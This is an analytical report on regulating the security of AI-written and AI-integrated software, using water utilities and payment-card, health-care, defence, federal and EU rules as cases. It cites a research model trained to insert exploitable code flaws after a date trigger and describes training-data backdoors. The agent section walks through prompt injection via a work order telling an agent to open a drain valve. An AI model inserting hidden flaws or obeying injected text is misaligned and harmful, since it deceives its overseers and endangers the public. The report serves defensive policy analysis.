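# Security regulation for software that contains or is written by AI: whom and what it can cover, and what it cannot secure

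## What AI changes in software security, and the case for regulating it

Software security means protecting computer programs, and whatever they control, from people who want to steal from them, disrupt them or take them over. Governments regulate it by requiring someone, such as a manufacturer or a user, to take protective measures and provide evidence that they did. The heaviest requirements usually apply to critical infrastructure, systems such as power, water, transport and health care whose failure would seriously harm the public.

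Artificial intelligence is now used in such software in three ways. A model can write the code, be a component of the finished program, or act through the program as an agent that reads information and carries out steps by itself. Software is AI-integrated if at least one of these applies. Much of the recent concern is about large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can produce code as well as prose. In industrial plants, it is still more common to use narrower kinds of machine learning that predict a quantity from sensor data.

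Engineers separate security from safety. According to Ludvigsen's *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025), security keeps a system from failing because of an adversary, while safety keeps it from failing through accident or bad design. A mistake in a waterworks' pump controller is a safety problem from the day an engineer installs the controller, and it also becomes a security problem once an attacker learns how to trigger it. Water Online's *From Warning To Reality* describes attacks on utilities through internet-exposed controllers as no longer hypothetical.

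### Three routes into a water utility

Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. They repeatedly read the sensors, run the program and update the outputs, and engineers call each cycle a scan. Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write the program for a pumping station. Two projects have already had models write control rules for water networks, according to *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

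The most likely problem is a program that looks right but fails in the plant. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had six models write controller programs for 100 tasks and ran the programs in simulated factories. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84 percent of the easy cases and 25 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. A typical faulty program told a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift without checking that the gripper was holding anything. A similar program at a waterworks would open a valve, wait ten seconds and start the pump even if the valve had stuck shut. Of the cases run with GPT-5.5 programs that had passed a basic check of format and connections, 37 percent ended in failure or a safety violation.

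The models had a single attempt and no tools, and newer ones will probably do better. But four workflows that added automatic verification brought no consistent improvement, which is more worrying. In one of them, the program passed all its generated checks and still could not do the job, because the program and the checks relied on the same misreading of a sensor. An attacker can also slip examples into a model's training data to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

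AI can also be a component of a system. In August 2026 a project involving the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts announced a 24-month trial in which machine learning will adjust the disinfectant dose at a water reclamation plant (*Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection*, Water Online, 2026). California requires disinfectant concentration multiplied by contact time to be at least 450 milligram-minutes per litre. The districts' Pomona plant has typically run well above that minimum because ordinary controls cannot predict sudden changes in flow. A model that predicts these changes would let the plant run closer to the minimum and save a projected $80,000 a year in chemicals.

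The surplus disinfectant also protects against mistakes, though, and a plant with less of it depends more on the model being right. The project team plans to run the model in "shadow mode" first, comparing its outputs with normal operation before it controls anything, and then to keep an operator supervising. These are sensible precautions against the hazards listed in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. Models become less accurate when the plant changes or the sensor data is poor, and operators who rely on them lose the skill to run the plant by hand. An attacker who can alter the data may be able to change the dose without changing any code. Utilities also don't always choose to have such a component. CISA notes that some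 industrial devices now come with AI built in, and that some of these may need an internet connection to work.

An agent combines a language model with software that can act. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a congressional subcommittee in June that a plain model can list the bugs in a program, while an agent can also email the list to someone. Wen and colleagues built an agent for a water utility in simulation. Their language model reads event schedules and predicts demand across a network of 97 nodes, and a separate optimiser then sets the pumps and valves. They did not let the language model set these itself because it might propose actions that are physically impossible or break operating limits, or answer too slowly.

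Their best version used 71 percent less energy than the same optimiser without the language model. However, it broke the minimum-pressure limit at a rate of 15 percent, compared with 3 percent for conventional rule-based control, which broke the maximum limit almost constantly. Other designs bring the model closer to the equipment. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) has it propose how much to drain from a treatment tank and for how long, within a list of permitted devices. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) has it recommend control actions for urban drainage, with a safety check as the last step. CISA and its partners advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

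AI agents introduce a new security weakness because text can attack them. For example, someone could type an instruction to open a drain valve into a maintenance work order that a utility's agent reads. This is called prompt injection, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists documents, tickets and the output of other tools as ways for it to arrive. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces the problem to the models themselves, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, and rates the known defences as partial. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of actions gives the firmest guarantee but makes the agent less useful. Because the weakness is in the model, an inspector could read every line of the utility's conventional software, find no error, and still miss it.

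The routes also overlap. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant for controller programming. Its access increases in steps, from conversation to deployment in a real plant, and an engineer controls each step that has real effects. If a regulator wrote one rule for AI-written code and another for AI agents, both would apply to this system.

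### The economic argument and its opponents

The usual argument for government intervention is that a utility, though it has every reason to keep its own pumps running, bears only part of the loss from a security breach. In an invented example, a serious breach would cost the utility $1 million and its customers and neighbours another $10 million. A security measure costing $200,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such a breach from 5 percent to 2 percent. The measure would save the utility an expected $30,000 a year (3 percent of $1 million), so the utility would not buy it. But it would save everyone together an expected $330,000 a year (3 percent of $11 million), which is more than it costs.

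More generally, a firm buys a security measure that costs *c* when Δ*p* × *L* > *c*, where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of a breach and *L* is the firm's own loss from one. The public gains whenever Δ*p* × (*L* + *E*) > *c*, where *E* is the loss to everyone else. Regulation targets the measures that meet the second condition but not the first.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found this reasoning behind many of the American compliance regimes they compared. (A compliance regime is a set of security requirements together with the means of checking and enforcing them.) They found a further argument in industries whose members depend on one another, where one firm's carelessness can harm firms that are careful. A power failure that began in Ontario in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the United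 States, and the electricity industry responded with voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and after a still larger blackout in 2003, Congress made such standards enforceable. A common standard also assures each firm that its competitors are spending money to meet it too.

The case for regulation is stronger when a catastrophe is possible, because *E* can then exceed anything a firm could pay. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. If a company's plant poisoned a town, the company might go bankrupt, but bankruptcy would limit the company's loss without helping the town.

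Opponents reply that the risk to their reputations already makes firms careful about security, and that leading AI developers in particular have the money, expertise and commercial motive to protect their systems. This argument has some merit for a company whose customers can leave, but little for a water utility, because households usually can't switch to another one.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Strict requirements can slow down even rich companies and help foreign competitors that don't face them. They are hardest on small firms, which have no security department to write the plans and risk assessments that regulators want to see, so the requirements can protect large incumbents from competition. Rules also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities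 in more than a decade.

Compliance paperwork can also weaken security. A firm can complete every prescribed step, conclude that it is secure and stop thinking about the risks. The paperwork takes staff time, which in a small utility may come from security work. The Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025) lists regulatory requirements among the legitimate priorities that get attention ahead of cybersecurity.

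Much of this is an argument about how regulation is designed. A regulator can scale duties to a firm's size and risk, supply templates and revise old guidance. But there is little evidence that regulation makes firms more secure, rather than just compliant. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes protect best, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated firms are. The economic argument also takes Δ*p* for granted. It explains why firms buy too little of a measure that works. Engineers have a fair idea of how well a second login factor or a separated network works, but they know much less about what works for a language model that reads work orders, and a legal duty to spend money does not provide that knowledge.

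### What every rule has to decide

A rule's scope is the set of actors, products, uses or events it applies to. Legislators have defined scope in at least six ways, and their choice determines who must act at the waterworks or among its suppliers.

| Line drawn around | Whom or what the rule reaches | What can fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The maker of the dosing controller, before sale | Software that the utility writes for itself |
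| Use | AI that does a listed job, such as controlling the water supply | The same model doing an unlisted job, such as drafting work orders |
| Operator | The utility, whatever software it runs | The utility's suppliers, unless a contract binds them |
| Supplier | A named company's products | The same flaw in another company's product |
| Origin | Code or parts from a named country | Flaws in domestic code |
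| Developer | The company that trained the model | What other companies build with the model |

None of these lines puts the duty on someone who can both see the whole system and change it. The utility knows its plant but usually cannot inspect a vendor's model, while the developer can retrain the model but may never learn that it is used to dose chlorine. CISA advises utilities to close part of this gap by contract, for instance by requiring vendors to explain how their products use AI and to supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software's components.

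Prescriptive rules name the measure a firm must take, such as encrypting certain data in a certain way. They are easy to understand and enforce, but they fit badly where sites differ. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research. Requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks on the building would be more effective. Outcome-based rules set an objective and let the firm choose the method, as the American rules for chemical facilities did with 18 performance standards. The regulator then has the difficult task of judging whether each firm's plan is good enough. Both kinds of rule are hard to apply to AI. Nobody can prescribe a measure that reliably stops prompt injection, and an objective such as "the agent shall resist manipulation" needs a way of measuring resistance.

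Regulators also need a way to check compliance. The cheapest is self-attestation, a signed statement by the regulated party that it meets the requirements. An independent assessor carries out an outside audit, and a government official carries out an inspection. Regulators also use incident reports and automated scans to decide where to look first. The choice of method usually depends on cost, because an agency can afford to inspect every nuclear plant but not every doctor's office. Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-attestation alone is not enough, because later audits in health care and defence found basic safeguards missing.

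### Where code comes from

Several of these lines depend on provenance, the record of where code came from. The word covers three different facts.

Sandelin (2026), who works on AI at a NATO agency, argues in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* that it is impossible to tell from finished code whether a person or an AI wrote it, because a function typed by a person is identical to the same function generated by a model. Only the tool that generates the code can record that an AI wrote it, at the moment of generation, and hardly anyone keeps such records.

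The published figures on how much code AI writes suffer from this. Sandelin collected three of them in March 2026:

- Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had generated 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's repositories. This is an executive's statement to an audience, and outsiders have no method for checking it.
- GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reports that its assistant Copilot writes 46 percent of the code in files where it is switched on. That is a vendor's own figure, and it leaves out every file where the tool is off.
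- Users of the coding tool Cursor accept about one billion lines of its code a day. The number has no total to set it against, and a developer may rewrite or delete an accepted line an hour later.

AI's share has very likely risen since. But these figures do not measure finished software, and a utility cannot use them to determine what is in its controllers.

Trade and security rules use "origin" to mean the country or company behind the code, as shown by corporate ownership, contracts and suppliers' declarations. Origin matters because it affects who can control the supplier. CISA warns that a business based abroad may have to obey a foreign government's directions against its customer's interests.

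Build history is the record of how source code became the program the customer installs, including the files, tools and machine used. It is good practice for the build system to sign this record so that a customer can detect a later substitution.

Proof of one of these facts does not prove another. In July 2025 an attacker used a flaw in the build process of Amazon's coding assistant to put a malicious instruction into the official version, which was publicly available for two days. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, and only a mistake in the attacker's code prevented damage. Its label still gave the correct company of origin. Conversely, a perfect build record ties a program to its source files but doesn't show who or what wrote them. If an engineer at an American company accepts code from a model trained in China, the company's records may well show an American product and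 the engineer's name.

Human programmers don't always act in good faith either. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library in nearly every Linux system. The contributor who added it had spent more than two years earning the project's trust with legitimate work.

### Process, artefact and behaviour

If provenance does not show that software is secure, a regulator has three other things to verify. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

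A process check establishes how an organisation works, for example that a second engineer reviews each change or that builds run on a protected machine. It suits auditors because processes leave documents behind. Process checks are harder to rely on, however, when AI writes the code. Ludvigsen argues that LLMs have trouble meeting the traceability duties in European security law. His evidence that models code badly dates from 2022 and 2023 and no longer holds, but his point about traceability does not depend on it. A reviewer's signature also means less when the reviewer could not ask the author what a line was for.

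An artefact check examines the software itself. A compiler confirms that a program is well formed, a scanner looks for known flaws, and a formal proof shows that the code has a stated property. A behaviour check runs the program and watches what it does. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of check on AI-written controller code. Of 9,632 attempts by eight models, 84 percent compiled and 72 percent gave the right outputs at every scan cycle.

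Testers can also miss faults by checking the outputs too rarely. One program in the study was supposed to shift four stored bits by one place, but it copied them in the wrong order, so a single new value overwrote all four. The outputs were wrong for two scans before a reset corrected them, so a tester who checked only the final scan would have passed the program. Among 157 faulty programs that Chen and colleagues examined in this way, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

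Even a check at every scan covers only the situations the tester thought to supply. An engineer can list most of them for a pump controller with a few sensors, but an agent that reads work orders can receive any text. The model inside the agent is also poorly suited to an artefact check, because it consists of billions of numbers rather than instructions an inspector can read, so checking it depends mostly on tests of behaviour. Sandelin recounts an experiment published in January 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which its researchers trained a model to write secure code under normal conditions and to insert exploitable flaws once the calendar year changed. A test that never supplied the later year would have missed this behaviour.

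## Security rules before AI: payment cards, health care, defence and federal software

Regulators had been checking the security of ordinary software for years before AI became part of it, and their record is a useful guide to what a compliance regime can achieve. Mitch and colleagues studied that record for RAND to learn how the US government might get AI developers to protect their systems better. They examined the rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, cloud services sold to federal agencies, health data and payment cards. For each regime they asked why it existed, who ran it and how it got firms to comply. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

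Mitch and colleagues compared regimes picked for their variety rather than running an experiment. Political bargaining had shaped each regime, so any given feature may be a concession. Because public data is scarce, their evidence mostly shows whether firms complied with the rules, and seldom whether those that did were harder to attack.

### What a regime needs

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and a body with the authority, expertise and staff to run the regime. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and more had security gaps.

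Regulators can lose their legal authority or run short of staff. CISA has been unable to enforce the rules for high-risk chemical plants since the law behind them expired in 2023. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, fell so far behind with applications that some agencies used services it had not authorised. The nuclear regulator copes by requiring plant operators to report performance figures and security events, then sending inspectors where problems recur. This is feasible when there are few plants and the regulator can withdraw a licence.

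Regulators enforce security rules mainly by fining firms, withdrawing benefits such as eligibility for government contracts, or publishing firms' failures. All three affect whether a firm considers a security measure worth buying, but they depend on verification, because a regulator can't punish a failure it hasn't discovered.

### The electricity grid

The best evidence for mandatory rules comes from the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, was responsible for the voluntary standards that followed the 1965 blackout. It had no legal power over companies that fell short of them, so it asked Congress for that power. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let it penalise companies that broke the standards. The industry still drafts them, and a federal commission approves and enforces them. Ten of the standards now cover critical infrastructure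 protection.

The industry's own organisation made the request. Utilities share electricity when demand is high, so a careful company has good reason to want its neighbours under the same rule. The argument that regulation burdens firms without benefiting them is therefore weak in a sector like this.

The grid is weaker evidence of how much the rules improved security. Mitch and colleagues give no figures for break-ins before and after 2005. They also cite a 2019 Government Accountability Office review, which found that the industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. Reliability is also easier to supervise than security, because everyone notices a blackout but an intruder in a control network may stay hidden for years.

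### Payment cards: buying a certificate

Researchers have come closer to testing the payment-card rules directly. Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands set up a council that maintains a Data Security Standard, with 12 requirements divided into 79 more detailed items. A shop must show that it complies to its bank, which must in turn show the card brands. Every shop fills in a questionnaire and buys a quarterly remote security scan. Only shops with more than six million transactions a year must have on-site audits, though some card brands and banks also want them from shops with more than one million. Most online shops are below both thresholds, so the questionnaire and the scan are the only checks on their compliance.

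Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scan on a working online shop they built with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them over the internet. The other six concerned how the shop stored passwords and card numbers, which no outsider can see. To comply, a shop had to fix 26 of the 29. The researchers ordered commercial scans as any customer would. After each scan they fixed only what the scanning company demanded, then ordered another until the shop passed.

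| Scanner | Price | On the council's approved list | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified a shop with serious flaws. Even the most thorough scanner missed two login forms open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or password. None of the six reported that the shop accepted logins over an unencrypted connection. Yet each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them attempts to find this sort of flaw.

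Worse, according to Rahaman and colleagues, five of the six companies detected problems that mean automatic failure under the council's own guide and ignored them. All six noticed, for example, that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but only two insisted that the shop close it off.

A scanning company has a commercial reason to be lenient, because a shop that keeps failing may take its business elsewhere. The same conflict of interest can arise wherever firms choose and pay their own assessors, as some manufacturers do in EU conformity assessment and as AI developers would under two of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch. Rahaman and colleagues thought the card industry could manage this conflict because a single council decides which scanners to approve. The council told them that it keeps changing its tests so that scanning companies can't prepare for them,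 and that it warns or removes companies after customers complain.

Six scanners and one artificial shop are a small sample, and the tests date from 2019. The researchers also ran a gentler scan, covering 17 of the flaws, on 1,203 websites that take card payments, to see whether real shops had similar problems. Of these sites, 86 percent had at least one flaw that a shop must fix, and 43 percent had two or more.

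The most common flaw behind the 86 percent figure, found on 63 percent of sites, was loading scripts from another website without checking that nobody had altered them. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to tamper with the script. Flaws that an attacker could use at once were rarer: 14 percent of sites handled sensitive information without encryption, and 9 percent ran remote-login software with known vulnerabilities. No site had left its database on the default password. The researchers assumed that most of these shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but could not confirm this. They did not look at whether the shops with more flaws lost more card data.

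The questionnaire is weaker evidence than the scan. Its longest version for shops has 340 questions, and a scanner can verify the answers to only 31. Another 271 concern company policies and the capabilities of the shop's own applications, and no outsider can verify those answers automatically. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, although a card brand may fine a shop if a breach later exposes one. The American retailer Target had compliant status when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013. The loss came through insecure practices inside its network, which a scan from the internet does not reach.

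### Health care: rules that hardly anyone checked

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to security rules that now cover more than a million American health-care providers, insurers and related firms. At first, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) mostly relied on these organisations to assess themselves. Its Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rules, ran pilot audits of 115 organisations in 2012 and a larger round in 2016 and 2017.

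The *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives the results. The office randomly selected 166 providers, insurers and data clearinghouses from groups of different kinds and sizes, along with 41 contractors that handle data for them. Each had ten working days to submit documents. Auditors then rated its compliance from 1 (requirement fully met) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt).

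The office audited 63 of the 166 on whether they had analysed the risks to electronic patient data and reduced those risks to a reasonable level. Nine of the 63 earned a 1 or 2 for analysing their risks, and four did for reducing them. The contractors did slightly better. Some organisations sent irrelevant papers, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent a template manual from an outside company, with no sign that anyone had adapted or used it. Many wrongly believed that buying a security product satisfied the rule.

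Because the office chose its subjects at random, these figures are better evidence about a whole industry than most audits provide. But the auditors reviewed only paperwork and did not visit anyone or test a computer. Depending on its records, a health care provider could have failed with well-protected machines or passed with an unpatched server.

HHS's own inspector general made a similar criticism in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), which found that the civil rights office had examined at most 8 of the 180 requirements in its own audit plan. Two of those eight came from the security rule, and both were administrative. The office had checked no physical safeguards and no technical ones, such as access controls.

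It also did little with what it found. More than 70 of the audited organisations had serious problems, but the office opened follow-up reviews of only three. It had begun no further audits by the time of the inspector general's review in June 2024, and it blamed a lack of money. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of its investigators fell from 130 to 91, with a low of 60 in 2022, while the complaints it received each year rose from 11,426 to 46,401. Reports of data breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87 percent between 2016 and 2022. That rise alone does not show that the rules were useless, because hackers were also attacking hospitals more often.

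The audits offer some evidence that the rules helped. One small provider sent the auditors an inadequate risk analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a thorough one from 2015. Many organisations answered the auditors' draft findings with detailed plans for improvement. But 20 of the 56 organisations that responded about risk analysis said they had misunderstood the law or the request, which suggests that years of self-assessment had not taught them what the law required.

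The civil rights office told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it could not force an organisation to fix a problem promptly, because the organisation may choose to pay a penalty instead. The inspector general replied that paying a penalty does not end the duty to comply. In July 2026 the inspector general closed three of its four recommendations as implemented, including one to audit technical and physical safeguards. It closed the fourth, on ensuring that organisations fix problems promptly, as unimplemented. The civil rights office's audits may therefore get better at finding weaknesses even if organisations are no more likely to fix them.

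### Defence: an audit that changed the rule

The US Department of Defense requires contractors to protect sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data, on their own networks. For years it relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. Between March 2015 and June 2018, contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the department, and the Secretary of Defense asked its inspector general to investigate.

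The result was the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defence industry association NDIA. Only nine of the 26 had contracts that the auditors could evaluate. Mitch and colleagues list the failings: contractors had no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), dealt badly with known vulnerabilities and protected the sensitive information poorly. The military had not noticed these failings. The armed services and defence agencies had no process for verifying contractors' security, the trade publication Inside Defense reported.

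The audit covered too few companies to support an estimate of the defence industry's failure rate. But the department had treated a contractor's statement as proof of security, and even a modest amount of checking found contractors that lacked basic protections their contracts required.

Under the revised Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department now requires many contractors to pass a third-party assessment before they can win a contract. The change took years to reach everyone. In its later *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, which covered universities and other research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that an interim assessment rule from November 2020 did not apply to existing contracts, so weaknesses on those contractors' networks could remain undetected.

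### Federal software: a signature and its withdrawal

In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had inserted a backdoor into updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which many federal agencies used. The agencies had installed the malicious code themselves, as part of a genuine update. President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity followed in May 2021 and aimed to use the government's buying power to change how suppliers develop software.

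In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out such orders, made this a requirement with memorandum M-22-18. Before using a supplier's software, an agency had to obtain a signed statement that the supplier followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That guidance centred on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for preparing an organisation, protecting its code, producing software with few flaws and responding to the flaws that remain.

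According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the definition of software included operating systems, applications, cloud services, firmware (the software built into a device) and any product containing software. It would have covered an AI product sold to an agency. A second memorandum, M-23-16, clarified that only the producer of the finished product had to sign, not the makers of its components. If a producer could not sign, the agency needed an extension from OMB to keep using the product.

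OMB and CISA published a common form for the purpose in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed four main statements: that the company developed and built the software in a secure environment; that it made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy; that it kept provenance records for both as far as feasible; and that it used automated tools or a comparable process to look for vulnerabilities, with a policy for fixing them before release. A deliberately false statement to the government can be a crime, so the signature carried more legal weight than a shop's answers on the payment-card questionnaire, but agencies did not routinely send anyone to check the supplier's statements.

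On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both memoranda. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (memorandum M-26-05), OMB's director, Vought (2026), complained that the old policy was "unproven and burdensome", put compliance ahead of "genuine security investments", distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. He supported none of these complaints with a study, a cost figure or an example.

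Vought's complaint about the lack of proof is fair, since the form had been in use for less than two years and nobody had shown that it prevented attacks. But much older regimes also lack good evidence, so withdrawing every unproven rule would leave few security rules in place. The same complaint applies to the replacement, because Vought told each agency to judge suppliers by its own assessment of the risks and gave no evidence that agencies do this well.

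The other complaints can also be answered. OMB could have added hardware, which the old policy neglected, without dropping software. M-22-18 gave agencies some room to ask for more than the form, since they could require a software bill of materials. As for the burden, a common form may well cost a supplier less than answering different questions from every agency it sells to.

Vought's best point is that compliance can displace security. The health-care audits found organisations that had bought manuals nobody used, and some software suppliers probably treated the form the same way. The defence department had much the same problem with its contractors' statements and added outside assessments, whereas OMB removed the requirement for a statement.

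After the withdrawal, agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and they may still use the common form, follow NIST's framework or write a contract that entitles them to a bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, the bill of materials should describe the running system rather than a test version. The Covington lawyers advised suppliers not to treat the memorandum as "a pass on software security". They were also unsure whether, or how quickly, agencies would develop their own processes. Agencies with strong security teams may well ask suppliers better questions than those on the form, but others may now ask very little.

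### Bad checking and bad requirements

One way to sort these failures is to ask whether the danger would have been gone if an honest and competent auditor had confirmed every item on the list. If so, the requirement was sound and the checking was at fault.

Most of what auditors found in defence was of this kind. Requiring multifactor authentication is sensible, and an assessor can check in an afternoon whether a contractor uses it. The open database in the payment-card test is an even clearer case, because the scanners had already detected it. The council only needed to make the scanning companies follow its guide.

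The SQL injection flaws are harder to classify. The standard rightly required shops to remove them, but a scan over the internet was a poor way to check whether they had. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general-purpose website scanners, two commercial and two open-source, and only one found either of the two flaws. So with the tools of 2019, stricter supervision of the approved scanners would not have been enough. An assessor with access to the shop's source code would have had a much better chance of finding the flaws, but many small shops could not have afforded one every quarter.

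In health care, the rule covered the right things, but the auditors examined too few of them. The law requires technical safeguards, and the office can test for them if it has the staff. Nobody made organisations fix the problems the auditors found, however, and more auditing will not change that.

The federal form is a different case because it checked only suppliers' processes. Even if auditors had visited every supplier and confirmed all four statements, the government would have learned that its suppliers worked carefully, but not whether a particular product contained a flaw that an attacker could use. Careful work does make some attacks harder, including the kind that SolarWinds suffered.

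The gap is wider for AI. A company selling an agent that reads maintenance work orders could have signed the form truthfully, and the agent might still have been open to prompt injection. NIST published a generative AI companion to its framework in July 2024, four months after the form. This AI profile adds practices for developing models, such as checking training data for signs of poisoning and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. These are good practices, and an auditor could check many of them. But an auditor who confirmed them all would know only how the developer worked, not how the model will respond to a work order nobody has tested it on.

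## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: regulating the product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to nearly everyone who sells connected hardware or software in the EU, and it sets requirements for both the product and the manufacturer's working methods. The American software form covered only the working methods of companies that sold to federal agencies. Manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties under the Act begin on 11 December 2027.

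Legislators wanted to solve two problems. Many products reach the market with vulnerabilities and then get too few updates, and buyers can't tell which products are secure. Putting the duty to secure products on the manufacturer makes economic sense because the manufacturer can fix a flaw once for every customer. Otherwise each customer, such as a water utility, would have to discover the flaw and work around it alone.

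### What counts as a product

A "product with digital elements" is hardware or software whose foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect connection to a device or network. Components count too if a company sells them separately. A pump controller, a chip inside it and the software for programming it may therefore each have a manufacturer with its own duties. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, even if another firm built it.

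The Act applies only to products supplied as part of a commercial activity. A free app can be commercial, for instance if the company uses it to sell other services. If a utility's engineer has a language model write a program for the utility's own pumping station, the Act sets no requirements for that program, because the utility isn't supplying it to anyone. A contractor who uses the same model to write the same program and sells it to the utility has a manufacturer's duties, although the two may agree to relax a few of them for a tailor-made product.

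Many products also depend on remote computers. The Act treats this remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software's design and the product needs the processing to perform one of its functions. One example is the cloud service that lets people open a smart lock by phone. A cloud service that another company developed independently is not part of the product, though a separate directive, NIS 2, covers cloud providers above a certain size.

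This distinction matters for AI because many products send queries to a model on another company's servers. Suppose a firm sells a water utility a maintenance agent that relies on a rented general-purpose model. The firm did not design the model, so it is probably not part of the product. The firm must still consider the model in its risk assessment and may have to check it as an outside component. The model's developer probably has no duties under the Act for that service. If the firm had built its own model and run it on its own servers, the Act would cover the whole agent, including the model, though the utility might not notice any difference.

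The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment, mostly because other EU laws already cover their security. It also excludes products developed exclusively for defence or national security, but it still covers an ordinary router used in a barracks. Governments may set stricter requirements for the products they buy and restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons such as foreign control.

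### Open-source software and its stewards

Anyone may read, change and redistribute open-source software, and commercial products contain a great deal of it. The Act places no duties on developers who make no money from their open-source software, or on volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's project. Many of them would probably have stopped if they had faced a manufacturer's paperwork and fines.

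The Act also creates a category between volunteer and manufacturer, the open-source software steward. This is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report attacks. The authorities cannot fine it, and it may not put the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software.

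Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the company that builds an open-source component into its product. The company must exercise due diligence, and how much it must do depends on the risk. The Act's preamble suggests looking for a CE marking, checking that the component gets regular security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running further security tests.

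Checking whether a component is maintained and whether it has known vulnerabilities would not have caught the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils. The attacker was an active contributor, so the project looked well maintained, and vulnerability databases did not list the backdoor because nobody had found it yet. These checks are good at finding neglected components, but a malicious one can easily pass them. The Act may help more after a flaw is discovered, because a manufacturer that finds one in a component must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written.

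### From risk assessment to fines

Suppose a company wants to sell a controller that uses machine learning to set the dose of disinfectant. It starts with a risk assessment covering the controller's likely uses, the plant around it and the years it will be in service. The Act lists 13 security properties, including secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, activity logs and the ability to receive security updates. The company must explain how the controller achieves each one or why it does not apply. Most of these requirements specify an outcome and let the company choose how to achieve it.

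One of the 13 requirements, that a product reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, is awkward for AI agents. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include prompt injection. Prompt injection is well known and has no complete defence, so on a literal reading no company could sell an agent that is open to it. A manufacturer would probably reply that a weakness is exploitable only if an attacker can use it effectively in practice, and that its agent can read work orders but cannot open valves. That reply is reasonable for an agent with few powers, but less so for one that controls equipment.

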